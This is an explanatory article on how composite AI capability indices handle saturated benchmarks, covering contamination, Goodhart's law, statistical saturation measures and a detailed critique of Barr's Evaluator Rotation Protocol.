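# Replacing Saturated Benchmarks in Composite AI Capability Indices: When to Retire, What to Add and How to Link the Series

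## Why does a composite AI index have to change its benchmarks?

A composite AI capability index combines a model's scores on several tests into one number. Its publishers add new models as they appear, and readers use the index to judge how fast AI is improving, so a given value has to represent the same level of capability this year as it did three years ago.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A typical example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for several years the standard test of what language models know. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents its 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model's solve rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly. On MMLU, answers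 are scored against a key, and blind guessing gives a solve rate of 25 percent.

Since a single test covers a narrow range of skills, index builders average several. If $s_i$ is a model's solve rate on benchmark $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that benchmark, with the weights adding up to 1, the index is

$$I = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n .$$

The set of benchmarks and their weights is called the basket, a term from price statistics. For example, a basket might contain three equally weighted benchmarks, of which A is easy, B is middling and C is hard. A model that solves 98 percent of A, 70 percent of B and 30 percent of C then has an index value of (98 + 70 + 30) / 3 = 66. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average like this one, while the Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated with a statistical model that estimates the ability of AI models and the difficulty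 of benchmarks together.

### Saturation

The model in the example can gain 34 more index points, but almost none of them can come from A. A benchmark can add at most its headroom (the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable one) times its weight, or $w_i(100 - s_i)$. For A, that is 2 points times one third, or about 0.7. If a later model halves its failures on every benchmark, its scores rise to 99, 85 and 65, and the index rises by 17 points to 83. A contributes only a third of a point to that rise. Once the scores reach 99, 97 and 95, the index can rise by only 3 more points, however much AI improves. The curve flattens, and a reader who doesn't know which benchmarks are in the index will mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress.

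The highest attainable score is often below 100 because answer keys contain mistakes. For *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had experts review questions carried over from MMLU, and the experts found 350 wrong answers and 385 questions with other defects. If 3 percent of a key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 97, and a score of 99 is a reason to suspect that the model has learned the key.

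Near the ceiling, chance also starts to outweigh real differences between models. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a solve rate of 98 percent has a sampling error of about one point, so two models at 97 and 98 percent could easily change places on another 200 tasks of the same kind. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss of separation as the core of saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models bunch together far below the ceiling, it calls this stagnation instead, because a new kind of model may separate the scores again. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise warns that no single raw score can mark saturation on every benchmark.

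Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. The exact count is less reliable than the general picture. When the researchers changed the settings of their measure, fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking from least to most saturated held up well. They also point out that saturation can be good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the task. But whether or not the scores reflect real mastery, a test that every leading model passes adds the same amount to each model's score, so it doesn't help an index tell them apart.

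Benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its data show that as models improve, harder tests become the useful ones for measuring progress. In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 92 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1 percent of a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. By August 2025, GPT-5 solved 91 percent of the mock AIME but only 27 percent of FrontierMath, which still had room to measure improvement.

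MMLU was created because earlier tests had saturated, and it then saturated too. GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2018, lasted about a year before top models passed human performance, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted little longer. Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU, a much broader test, to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". In September 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it, against an estimated 89.8 percent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in March 2023, and according to Wang and colleagues, nearly all the leading models of early and mid 2024 still scored between 86 and 87 percent.

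MMLU-Pro, a replacement for MMLU, appeared in June 2024. It dropped the 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, added harder problems from other sources, and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 72.6 percent. It led the older GPT-4 Turbo by nine points, whereas the same two models had been only one point apart on MMLU.

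Harder tests followed, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to resist a web search, and Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers of the latter rejected any question that leading models could already answer, which lowered the initial scores by design. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 13.4 percent at the release in January 2025, and the organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of the year. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports top scores that June of above 85 percent on the hardest part of GPQA and about 21 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. An index that had kept MMLU at a fixed weight from 2020 onward would have shown almost no progress on that component after the spring of 2023.

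### Contamination and training for the test

Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability. The most obvious cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close variants of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways this can happen. Developers who gather text from the web may collect the benchmark's own files, or they may collect blog posts, teaching notes and worked solutions that repeat its questions. They may fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on material that includes benchmark-like questions. Someone may also add test items to the training data deliberately to raise a model's leaderboard rank.

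Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, to see how much of the benchmark appears online. They flagged 13.8 percent of the questions, those for which the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. A question's presence on the web does not prove that any model learned it, so they also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions, replacing each key name with a description and keeping the correct answer the same. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5 percent on the originals to 54.5 percent on the rewritten versions.

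The seven-point drop is less reliable than it looks. Two of the models lost 14.6 points each, while GPT-4o gained slightly. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2 percent on the original questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in how it was run or scored. Without it, the average drop is 7.7 points. A question that describes a treaty without naming it may also be harder, even for people, so memorisation may not explain the whole loss. The paper's most striking figure, that 72.5 percent of questions trigger signs of memorisation, is even less reliable because it depends on models filling in a missing word or a missing wrong option, which they can often do from context alone. The evidence supports only a modest conclusion, that a fair number of MMLU questions are on the open web with their answers and that several models did clearly worse when the wording changed.

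Developers can raise a score even when the test has not leaked. They can commission practice material in the test's format, or use benchmark results to choose among candidate versions of a model. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed target is a large part of why benchmarks saturate. Of the benchmarks released in the two years before their study, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend fits their explanation, but it is not statistically significant by itself, and they say their analysis does not identify the cause.

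In the three-benchmark basket, if memorised answers raised one benchmark's score by seven points, the index would rise by about 2.3 points. Such contamination makes progress look too fast. Saturation has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Contamination also makes a benchmark saturate sooner.

The general rule behind this is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. The law comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed the money supply, and the economist Charles Goodhart examined the poor results in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), originally a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists that paper as the first to refer to the law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy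 and Goodhart, 2023) repeats Goodhart's wording, that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart describes what he had seen. Central banks that wanted to control inflation tended to target whichever measure of money had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst affected were those for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart recalls his remark as a "throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The later version that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

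An index builder is in much the same position as those central banks. The builder picks a benchmark because its scores have so far tracked general ability, and publication then gives developers a reason to raise those scores by any means available. Hennessy and Goodhart model a simple version of this problem, in which a statistician publishes a prediction formula and people can spend resources to distort its inputs. The more weight the formula gives an input, the more they gain by distorting it.

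The same reasoning applies to a basket of benchmarks. Suppose a developer values each index point at 1 and spends $\tfrac{c}{2}a^2$ to raise the score on one benchmark by $a$ points without improving the model. If the benchmark has weight $w$ in the index, the developer does best by choosing $a = w/c$, which inflates the index by $w^2/c$. With $n$ equally weighted benchmarks the total inflation is $1/(nc)$, so a basket of ten still has a tenth of the inflation of a single test. Constant inflation would not affect the trend, but the inflation probably grows, because practice material accumulates around a public test and makes each further point easier to gain.

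### The fixed-basket dilemma

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one lowers the index even if the model stays the same. Suppose the builder replaces A, where the example model scores 98, with a new benchmark D, where it scores 20. The index falls from 66 to (70 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 40. A year later, a better model scores 80 on B, 45 on C and 35 on D, for an index of about 53. The published values therefore show a fall from 66 to 53 over a year in which AI improved. On the old basket, with a score of 99 on A, the new model's index would have been about 75.

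A fixed basket of benchmarks gradually stops measuring progress, but changing the basket breaks the comparison with the past. Recomputing the whole history on the new basket sometimes helps, but old models may no longer be available to run. Even when they are, a test hard enough for today's models will often be too hard to tell older ones apart, which flattens the early part of the series. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-4 and the much weaker Llama 3 8B both score 1 percent on the mock mathematics competition.

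Anyone who maintains such an index has to decide when to retire a benchmark, what to add and how to join the new series to the old. Retiring a benchmark too early discards a test that still distinguishes between models and requires an extra join, while waiting too long leaves a test in the average that no longer does. A replacement needs headroom, but it can't be so hard that every model scores near zero, and it has to test something close enough to the old index's subject that the number keeps its meaning. Joining the series requires a rule that converts the 40 in the example back into a 66, and the choice of rule affects how fast the index appears to grow from then on.

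## What does a written rotation protocol prescribe?

An index builder who makes these three decisions case by case can choose the timing and method that make the curve look best. Rules written in advance limit that freedom. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, proposes an Evaluator Rotation Protocol that covers all three decisions in a few sentences. Barr is the sole author and has not reported a first rotation under the protocol, so the only way to test it is to work through its wording with numbers.

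The paper offers private equity investors, consultants and managers a way to score a company's progress with AI against what its industry allows. A company's score is the average of its ratings, from 0 to 10, on six dimensions, such as its data infrastructure and the share of its staff who use AI tools. JPMorgan Chase scores 8.22, and Zions Bancorporation, a regional bank in the western United States, scores 3.80. Each industry has a ceiling that rises as AI improves, and the paper uses the gap between a company's score and that ceiling to help estimate how much money the company could make from further use of AI.

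The link between AI progress and the ceiling is a capability index, $C_t$:

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{base score} \times \min\bigl(1 + \theta\,(C_t - 1),\ 1.35\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is the industry's sensitivity to AI progress. Large commercial banks have a base score of 7.83 and a $\theta$ of 0.22. With $C_t$ at 1.90, the value for December 2025, their ceiling is 7.83 × 1.198, or 9.38, which leaves Zions a gap of 5.58 points. If $C_t$ stopped rising because its benchmarks were saturated, the ceilings would stop rising too, and firms that kept adopting AI would seem to be catching up with a frontier that had in fact moved.

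### How the capability index is built

$C_t$ is a weighted average over seven domains, $C_t = \sum_k \omega_k b_{k,t}$, where $b_{k,t}$ is the best published score in domain $k$ at the end of quarter $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights reflect expert judgement of how much each domain matters to businesses.

| Domain | Representative benchmarks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC | 0.20 |
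| Mathematical reasoning | MATH, GSM8K | 0.15 |
| Code generation | HumanEval, MBPP, SWE-bench | 0.15 |
| Images and text together | MMMU, ChartQA | 0.10 |
| Agents and tool use | WebArena, WorkArena, ToolBench | 0.15 |
| Medicine, finance and law | MedPerf, FinBench, LegalBench | 0.15 |
| Long documents and retrieval | RULER, LongBench | 0.10 |

$C_t$ describes the whole field, whereas the index in the earlier three-benchmark example described one model. Each domain's score comes from whichever model family holds the record. If one company leads in mathematics and another in code, $C_t$ includes both records and can be higher than any single model's average. Barr leaves out families with scores in fewer than three of the seven domains, so that a specialist with one very high score can't distort the total.

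A record score tends to be too high because it is the best of several noisy scores. If five models are equally good and each score has an independent sampling error of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 2.3 points above their true level. The excess grows as more models are tested, even if none of them is better.

To keep a sudden record from jolting the industry ceilings, Barr smooths the series:

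$$C_t^{\text{smooth}} = 0.5\,C_t^{\text{raw}} + 0.5\,C_{t-1}^{\text{smooth}}$$

A spike that lasts a single quarter enters the smoothed index at half its size and shrinks to about 6 percent of its original size three quarters later. Smoothing also delays real advances. If the raw index rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and stays there, the smoothed index rises to 0.75, then 0.775, then about 0.79.

Most domains contain two or three benchmarks but contribute one score, and Barr does not explain how to combine them. Averaging them would let a hard benchmark lower the domain's score. Using the highest score instead would mean that the easiest benchmark determined the domain's score, and the harder ones would have no effect until a model scored higher on one of them.

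### The three rules

Barr wants the protocol to deal with two problems: models reaching the ceiling of a benchmark, and developers optimising for benchmarks that matter commercially. The rules are, in substance:

1. If the mean solve rate of the top five frontier models on a benchmark exceeds 90 percent, that benchmark leaves the basket in the next annual cycle.
2. Its replacement must be out-of-distribution relative to the remaining benchmarks, meaning that it differs from them in kind. An independent laboratory must have validated it, and its scores must correlate with performance on real tasks in a relevant industry.
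3. At each rotation, the builder computes $C_t$ on the old and the new basket over an overlap window of 90 days and chains the two series at the changeover, in the way that statistical offices link consumer price indices.

The retirement rule benefits from using a fixed number. An outsider with the five scores could check whether a benchmark was due for retirement, and a builder who kept it past that point would have to explain why. However, none of the rules covers contamination. A benchmark whose answers have leaked can stay at 70 percent for years without triggering retirement, and the independent check applies only to new benchmarks. The protocol's only defence against training for the test is to replace benchmarks on which scores have already reached the top.

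### The retirement trigger

The trigger uses the mean score of five models, while $C_t$ uses only the best score. If the top five models score 97, 95, 92, 84 and 80 percent on a benchmark, their mean is 89.6 and the benchmark stays. But $C_t$ uses the 97, which can rise by only 3 points. If that benchmark alone set the score of a domain with a weight of 0.15, it could add at most 0.45 points to the raw index on a 100-point scale. If the weakest of the five then improves from 80 to 83, the mean rises to 90.2 and the benchmark becomes due for retirement, even though the best score is still 97.

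A retirement trigger based on the best score would suit $C_t$ better than one based on the mean, because $C_t$ is an index of records. A benchmark can't raise the index any further once its best score is 100, whether the model solved the problems or memorised the answers. The mean does prevent one model trained on leaked answers from retiring a benchmark by itself, since a score of 100 alongside four scores of 80 averages only 84, but the suspect 100 still enters the index. The drawback of a best-score trigger is that one contaminated model could retire a benchmark that still separates the others.

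The result also depends on which five models are chosen, and Barr gives no rule for choosing them. $C_t$ can't be used to rank models, because it does not score them individually. If developers' minor variants count separately, two close relatives of the leader, both scoring 96, might replace the models scoring 84 and 80. The mean would then rise to 95.2, and the benchmark would have to be retired even though AI had not advanced.

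A benchmark can also stop separating the leading models before their mean score reaches the 90 percent retirement threshold. This happened to MMLU in 2024, when the leading models' scores had clustered around a mean well under 90. Errors in the answer key can also prevent a benchmark from ever reaching the threshold, as when a perfect model could score only 89 percent. Other index builders and researchers use different retirement criteria, such as whether the top scores are statistically distinguishable.

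Annual reviews also delay retirement. If the builder reviews the basket every January and a benchmark passes 90 percent in February, it stays for another eleven months. On a stricter reading of "the next annual cycle", the January review only establishes that the benchmark is due for retirement, and the builder removes it a year later, almost two years after it passed 90 percent. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate in one to three years, so either delay is a large part of a benchmark's useful life. Barr also warns that any assessment built on a fixed idea of AI capability becomes outdated within 18 to 24 months.

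The trigger is hard to apply even to the paper's own figures. They include GPT-5.2's December 2025 scores of 100 percent on AIME 2025, the American mathematics competition, and 93.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate science test. Barr cites the AIME result as an example of saturation but singles out SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, as the benchmark "approaching the saturation trigger", with a score of 80. All of these scores come from one model, and the paper does not give the four others needed for each benchmark to tell whether the rule applies.

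### Replacements and the time horizon

The planned successors are FrontierMath, on which GPT-5.2 scored 40.3 percent, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, on which it scored 52.9 percent. Both scores left ample room for improvement, but the two benchmarks are odd replacements for a software test. If FrontierMath were given the code domain's whole weight, mathematics would make up 30 percent of the index and code would disappear from it. If the domain weights stay fixed, FrontierMath can only join the mathematics domain, and the gap in the code domain remains. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark on which GPT-5.2 scored 55.6 percent in the same set of figures, would fill that gap, but it is less clearly out-of-distribution.

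The replacement rule contains a conflict, because a new benchmark must differ in kind from everything already in the index but also fit one of its seven existing domains if the weights are to keep their meaning. The more closely a builder follows the wording, the more each rotation changes what the index measures, and Barr sets no limit on that change. The rule also does not specify how strongly a benchmark must correlate with real work or what a laboratory must do to validate it. The paper reports neither a correlation nor a validation for the two planned successors.

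ARC-AGI-2 also shows how quickly a benchmark can lose headroom. The best score in the paper's 2024 column is 4 percent, so models closed about half the distance to the top within roughly a year. A benchmark chosen at one annual review could be close to retirement by the next.

For agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, the preferred measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. An agent with a 60-minute horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Barr cites METR's finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four months.

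The retirement trigger, a solve rate above 90 percent, can never apply to a time horizon, the measure that the replacement rule prefers, because a time horizon fixes the success rate at 50 percent and varies the length of the tasks. The horizon also doesn't fit the formula for $C_t$, which takes scores between 0 and 1. Someone has to convert minutes into such a score, and the conversion largely determines how fast the domain appears to improve. The paper lists horizons of 1 minute in 2020, 15 minutes in 2024 and at least 60 minutes in 2025. The later gain is more than three times the earlier one in minutes (45 against 14), but only about half of it in doublings (2 against 3.9). If 60 minutes counted as a full score, the measure would be saturated as soon as it entered the basket.

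In the supplement, Barr recommends that the time horizon become the main driver of the index as other benchmarks saturate. The index would then lose the protection that a broad basket gives against optimisation for a single test, and the protocol would have no rule for retiring the time horizon.

### The overlap window

$C_t$ has one value per quarter, so a 90-day overlap window normally contains a single observation of each basket, or two if it opens on the last day of a quarter. A builder can compute a link factor, the ratio of old-basket to new-basket values, from one pair of values, but can't tell how much that ratio would vary from quarter to quarter. Any error in the link factor will stay in every later value of the index.

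Using published records adds a bias. Developers tend to report results on the tests that interest their customers, which may not include a benchmark about to leave the basket. If no developer publishes a new score on the old benchmark during the window, its record stays the same while new models raise the record on its successor, so the ratio of old to new is too low. The builder could prevent this by running the same models on both baskets, but the protocol does not require it.

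Barr wants the link to preserve the continuity of the smoothed series, but does not specify whether to calculate the ratio from raw or smoothed values, or whether to average it over the window or use the value on the final day. These choices give different results whenever scores are changing. Barr also calls for the industry scores to be recalibrated if $C_t$ changes by more than 15 percent, so a poorly measured link could trigger a recalibration even if AI capabilities had not changed.

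### Two lists of benchmarks

Readers need to know what is in the basket before they can follow a protocol for changing it. The benchmarks in the weight table above differ from those Barr uses to document progress. Barr introduces the second list as the seven domains that make up $C_t$, but it has nine entries: MMLU-Pro, SWE-Bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, AIME 2025, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-2, MMMU and the METR time horizon. Only MMMU appears under the same name in both lists. The progress list has nothing on medicine, finance, law or long documents, which together carry a quarter of the weight.

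The weight table includes GSM8K. GPT-4 solved 92 percent of it in March 2023, and five frontier models very likely averaged more than 90 percent by the time of the paper, three years later. The supplement lists WebArena, WorkArena, ToolBench and MedPerf as proposed future extensions of the index, but the weight table counts all four as present members.

The eight percentages in the progress list for late 2025 have an unweighted mean of about 74. The raw index for 2024 was already 74.8 on the same 100-point scale, so a builder who switched from one list to the other without linking them could show no progress over a year in which GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 appeared.

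The progress list itself joins an old test to a harder one without an adjustment. It gives a 2020 score of 43.9 percent for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that did not exist until June 2024. The figure matches GPT-3's score on the original MMLU. The list then gives 76.2 percent for 2024, a rise of about 32 points. On MMLU, the leading models had by then reached 86 to 87 percent, a rise of roughly 43 points. The list therefore understates the improvement by about a quarter, an error that the overlap window should prevent.

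### An unexplained scale

A weighted average cannot exceed 1 if none of the scores exceeds 1 and the weights add up to 1. Barr reports raw values below this limit, 0.520 for 2022 and 0.748 for 2024, with a smoothed value of 0.741 at the end of 2024. The values used in the industry ceilings are 1.00 for 2020, 1.62 for 2024 and 1.90 for December 2025. The two series must be on different scales, but the paper does not state the conversion.

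The simplest way to get from 0.741 to 1.62 is to divide by the value for 2020, which would have to be about 0.457. Perfect scores in all seven domains would then give an index of 1 / 0.457, or about 2.19, but the paper projects 2.49 for 2027. On this reading, the index could reach 2.49 only after a rotation, with a link factor raising it above the old maximum, so the forecast depends on the least developed part of the protocol.

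The projection's base year also seems to have changed. Barr describes the projection as three years of 20 percent annual growth from 2024, which would take the index from 1.62 to 2.80. A result of 2.49 requires a starting point of about 1.44, which is the ratio of the raw value for 2024 to the raw value for 2022. Elsewhere, the formal definition sets the index to 1 in the first quarter of 2024, and a test on past data sets it to 1 in 2021.

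The choice of base year affects the firms' results more than any single benchmark does. If the index is set to 1 in 2024, the rise from 1.62 to 1.90 brings it to only about 1.17. The ceiling for large banks then falls from 9.38 to roughly 8.1, which cuts Zions' gap from 5.58 to about 4.3 and puts JPMorgan, at 8.22, slightly above the ceiling. A link factor can keep the series continuous when the basket changes, but it can't resolve uncertainty about the starting point.

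### Missing details and a second "evaluator rotation"

For the full protocol, Barr refers readers to a governance checklist in the fourth part of the supplement, but that part has no such checklist. It contains a guide to public data on firms, a survey for managers, sensitivity tables, ideas for further benchmarks and documentation for a spreadsheet. The third part is supposed to contain the full weights and methodology of $C_t$, but it contains robustness and validity tests of the industry and firm scores instead. The weights are in an appendix to the main paper, and the rescaling is in neither the appendix nor the third part.

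The published code doesn't fill the gap. *AITG Framework* (Barr, 2026) describes three programs: a simulation of the value estimates, a set of stress tests and a tool that builds the spreadsheet. It describes no program that computes $C_t$ from benchmark scores or carries out a rotation. Anyone who scores a new firm has to enter the industry ceiling as a finished number, so the capability index must be calculated before the code runs.

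The paper's main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.818 between ten firms' reconstructed 2021 scores and the change in their profit margins over the next two years. This result does not test the protocol, because Barr fixes $C_t$ at 1.00 for that exercise, which removes the effect of AI progress on the ceilings, and neither adds nor retires any benchmarks.

Barr also uses "evaluator rotation" to mean rotating the people who do the scoring, in a discussion of how firms might game their own scores. Teams change every year, and no team scores the same company again within 24 months. The builder announces the parameters before each scoring cycle, keeps them fixed until it ends and archives the inputs for outside auditors. Barr attributes these provisions to the benchmark protocol, which does not contain them. They would be useful there, because a builder who had to fix the list of five models,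 the conversion of the time horizon and the linking formula before seeing the year's scores would find it much harder to choose the version with the better-looking curve.

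## When should a benchmark be retired?

Barr's protocol retires a benchmark when the top five models' mean score reaches 90 percent. An index builder could instead check whether the leading scores still differ by more than chance, calculate how much information about ability the results still provide, or forecast when the benchmark will saturate. These methods often give different answers for the same benchmark, and two of the main reasons are faulty answer keys and small test sizes.

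### A fixed score

A fixed threshold is easy for outsiders to check and requires no data on individual questions. Developers and readers can also see when a benchmark is approaching it.

However, errors in the answer key can permanently keep scores below the retirement threshold. If 12 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 88 percent, and models will probably reach the threshold only if they have learned some of the wrong answers through contamination.

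Error rates of this size occur in practice. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI model, describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3 percent. The share ranged from 0.6 percent of AraDiCE-Culture, a test of cultural knowledge, to 18.2 percent of MedAraBench, a medical test. A defective question doesn't always lose a perfect model a point, because a poorly worded question may still have the right answer in the key. For about half of the removed questions, at least two of the audit's three judges attributed the defect to a wrong answer key. If that proportion held for MedAraBench, a perfect model would score about 91, and the top five models would have to average within a point of that score before the benchmark could be retired. The audit may have missed some errors, because it could not detect defects in questions that all its chosen models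 answered correctly.

Grading software causes further losses. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which examined nine widely used benchmarks, gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". It also found invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high-school mathematics section that an earlier team's revisions had missed. Errors can also pass from an old benchmark to its successors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for suspect questions with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. It found mistakes from GSM8K and from the MMLU-Pro answer key in later benchmarks that reused the material unchanged.

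A builder can correct the threshold by estimating the real ceiling and retiring the benchmark when scores reach 90 percent of it. With a ceiling of 88, the threshold becomes 79. But the estimate needs a fairly large audit. If experts check 200 randomly chosen questions and find 24 faulty ones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7.5 to 16.5 percent, so the corrected threshold could be anywhere from 75 to 83.

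A fixed score threshold also doesn't account for the number of questions in a benchmark. On 10,000 questions, scores of 92 and 93 percent are about 2.7 standard errors apart (the standard error is the typical size of chance variation), so the test can still rank those two models after their scores pass the threshold. On 200 questions, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

### Loss of separation

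Akhtar and colleagues compare the leading scores with one another, so they don't need a known ceiling. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. The calculation has four steps, where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two models' scores and $n$ is the number of questions.

1. Reduce the number of questions to an "effective" number, $n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$. The default is $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives the square root of $n$.
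2. Calculate the standard error of the gap:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

3. Divide the gap by its standard error: $R = (s_1 - s_5)/SE_\Delta$.
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: $S = \exp(-R^2)$. A value near 1 means that the leaders are tightly bunched.

Saturation counts as very low for values below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high above 0.9.

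For example, if the top five models score between 90 and 94 percent on a benchmark of 198 questions, the effective number of questions is about 14 and the 4-point gap has a standard error of 10.2 points. This gives $R = 0.39$ and $S = 0.86$, which is high saturation. With the same scores but the full 198 questions ($\alpha = 1$), the standard error falls to 2.7 points, $R$ rises to 1.47 and $S$ drops to 0.11, which is low saturation.

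Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the full count would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and so very low saturation. When they switched to the full count, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but which benchmarks a rule such as "retire at 0.7" removed would depend mostly on the value of $\alpha$.

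Measuring the gap in ordinary standard errors is simpler for a retirement decision. The last column of this table shows the researchers' case studies recalculated with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, best to fifth (points) | Saturation index (default) | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
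| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

The usual cut-off for a real difference, 1.96 standard errors, applies to two models picked in advance. The builder instead compares the best and worst of five, and even if all five were equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors. A cut-off of about 2.7 allows for this. At that cut-off, LiveBench and MATH-500 no longer separate their leaders, LiveCodeBench only just does, and the other two clearly do. The gap of 1.47 in the 198-question example is also below the cut-off.

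Results for individual questions can change this verdict, because all the models answer the same questions. On a 198-question test, scores of 94 and 90 percent are eight questions apart. If the leader solved every question the other model did plus eight more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1 percent of the time. If the leader instead solved 14 questions that the other missed and missed 6 that the other solved, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 12 percent of the time. Index builders can make this comparison if they run the tests themselves, but not from published totals alone.

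The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling. The formula measures only how close the top scores are to each other, because it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. LiveBench's saturation index is close to the maximum, but its leading models score only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a case where stagnation ended when a new kind of model arrived. Anyone who had retired it during the stagnation would have lost the test just before it became informative again.

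This affects how to read the finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation. Fourteen of the 29, including LiveBench, are in the top category, with an index of at least 0.9. The total therefore includes some benchmarks that may yet recover, and it would be lower with the full question count. All 29 need a closer look, but many may be worth keeping.

When the leading models' scores bunch together, a benchmark may have no room left even if those scores are low. If 12 percent of a test's answer key is wrong, perfect models would all score 88 percent. Faulty grading contributed to the plateau on SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct solutions. To tell whether scores have stalled temporarily or reached the limit set by grading errors, someone has to read the questions that every leading model gets wrong.

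### Loss of information about ability

A benchmark measures ability less precisely near its ceiling, even though the standard error of the score is smaller there. On 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a solve rate of 50 percent and 1 point at 98 percent. But each point near the ceiling represents a larger difference in ability, which more than offsets the smaller standard error.

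Psychometricians usually measure ability in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a solve rate $p$. Going from 50 to 60 percent is a rise of 0.41 on this scale, while going from 98 to 99 percent, which halves the failures, is a rise of 0.70. A small change in $p$ changes the log-odds by $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ times as much. Multiplying this by the standard error of the solve rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives the standard error in log-odds:

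$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The information each question provides about ability is $p(1-p)$. It is greatest when $p$ is 50 percent and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 100 percent.

| Solve rate | Information per question | Standard error in log-odds, 200 questions | Questions needed to match 200 at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 556 |
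| 95% | 0.048 | 0.32 | 1,053 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.51 | 2,551 |

If all the questions are equally hard, a trigger based on information per question is the same as a score threshold, because each value of $p(1-p)$ corresponds to only one solve rate above 50 percent. Calculating the information gives a reason for choosing a particular threshold. At a solve rate of 90 percent, a question provides 36 percent of its maximum information, and at 95 percent it provides only 19 percent. The calculation also accounts for length, so a long benchmark can stay in the basket at a score that would disqualify a short one.

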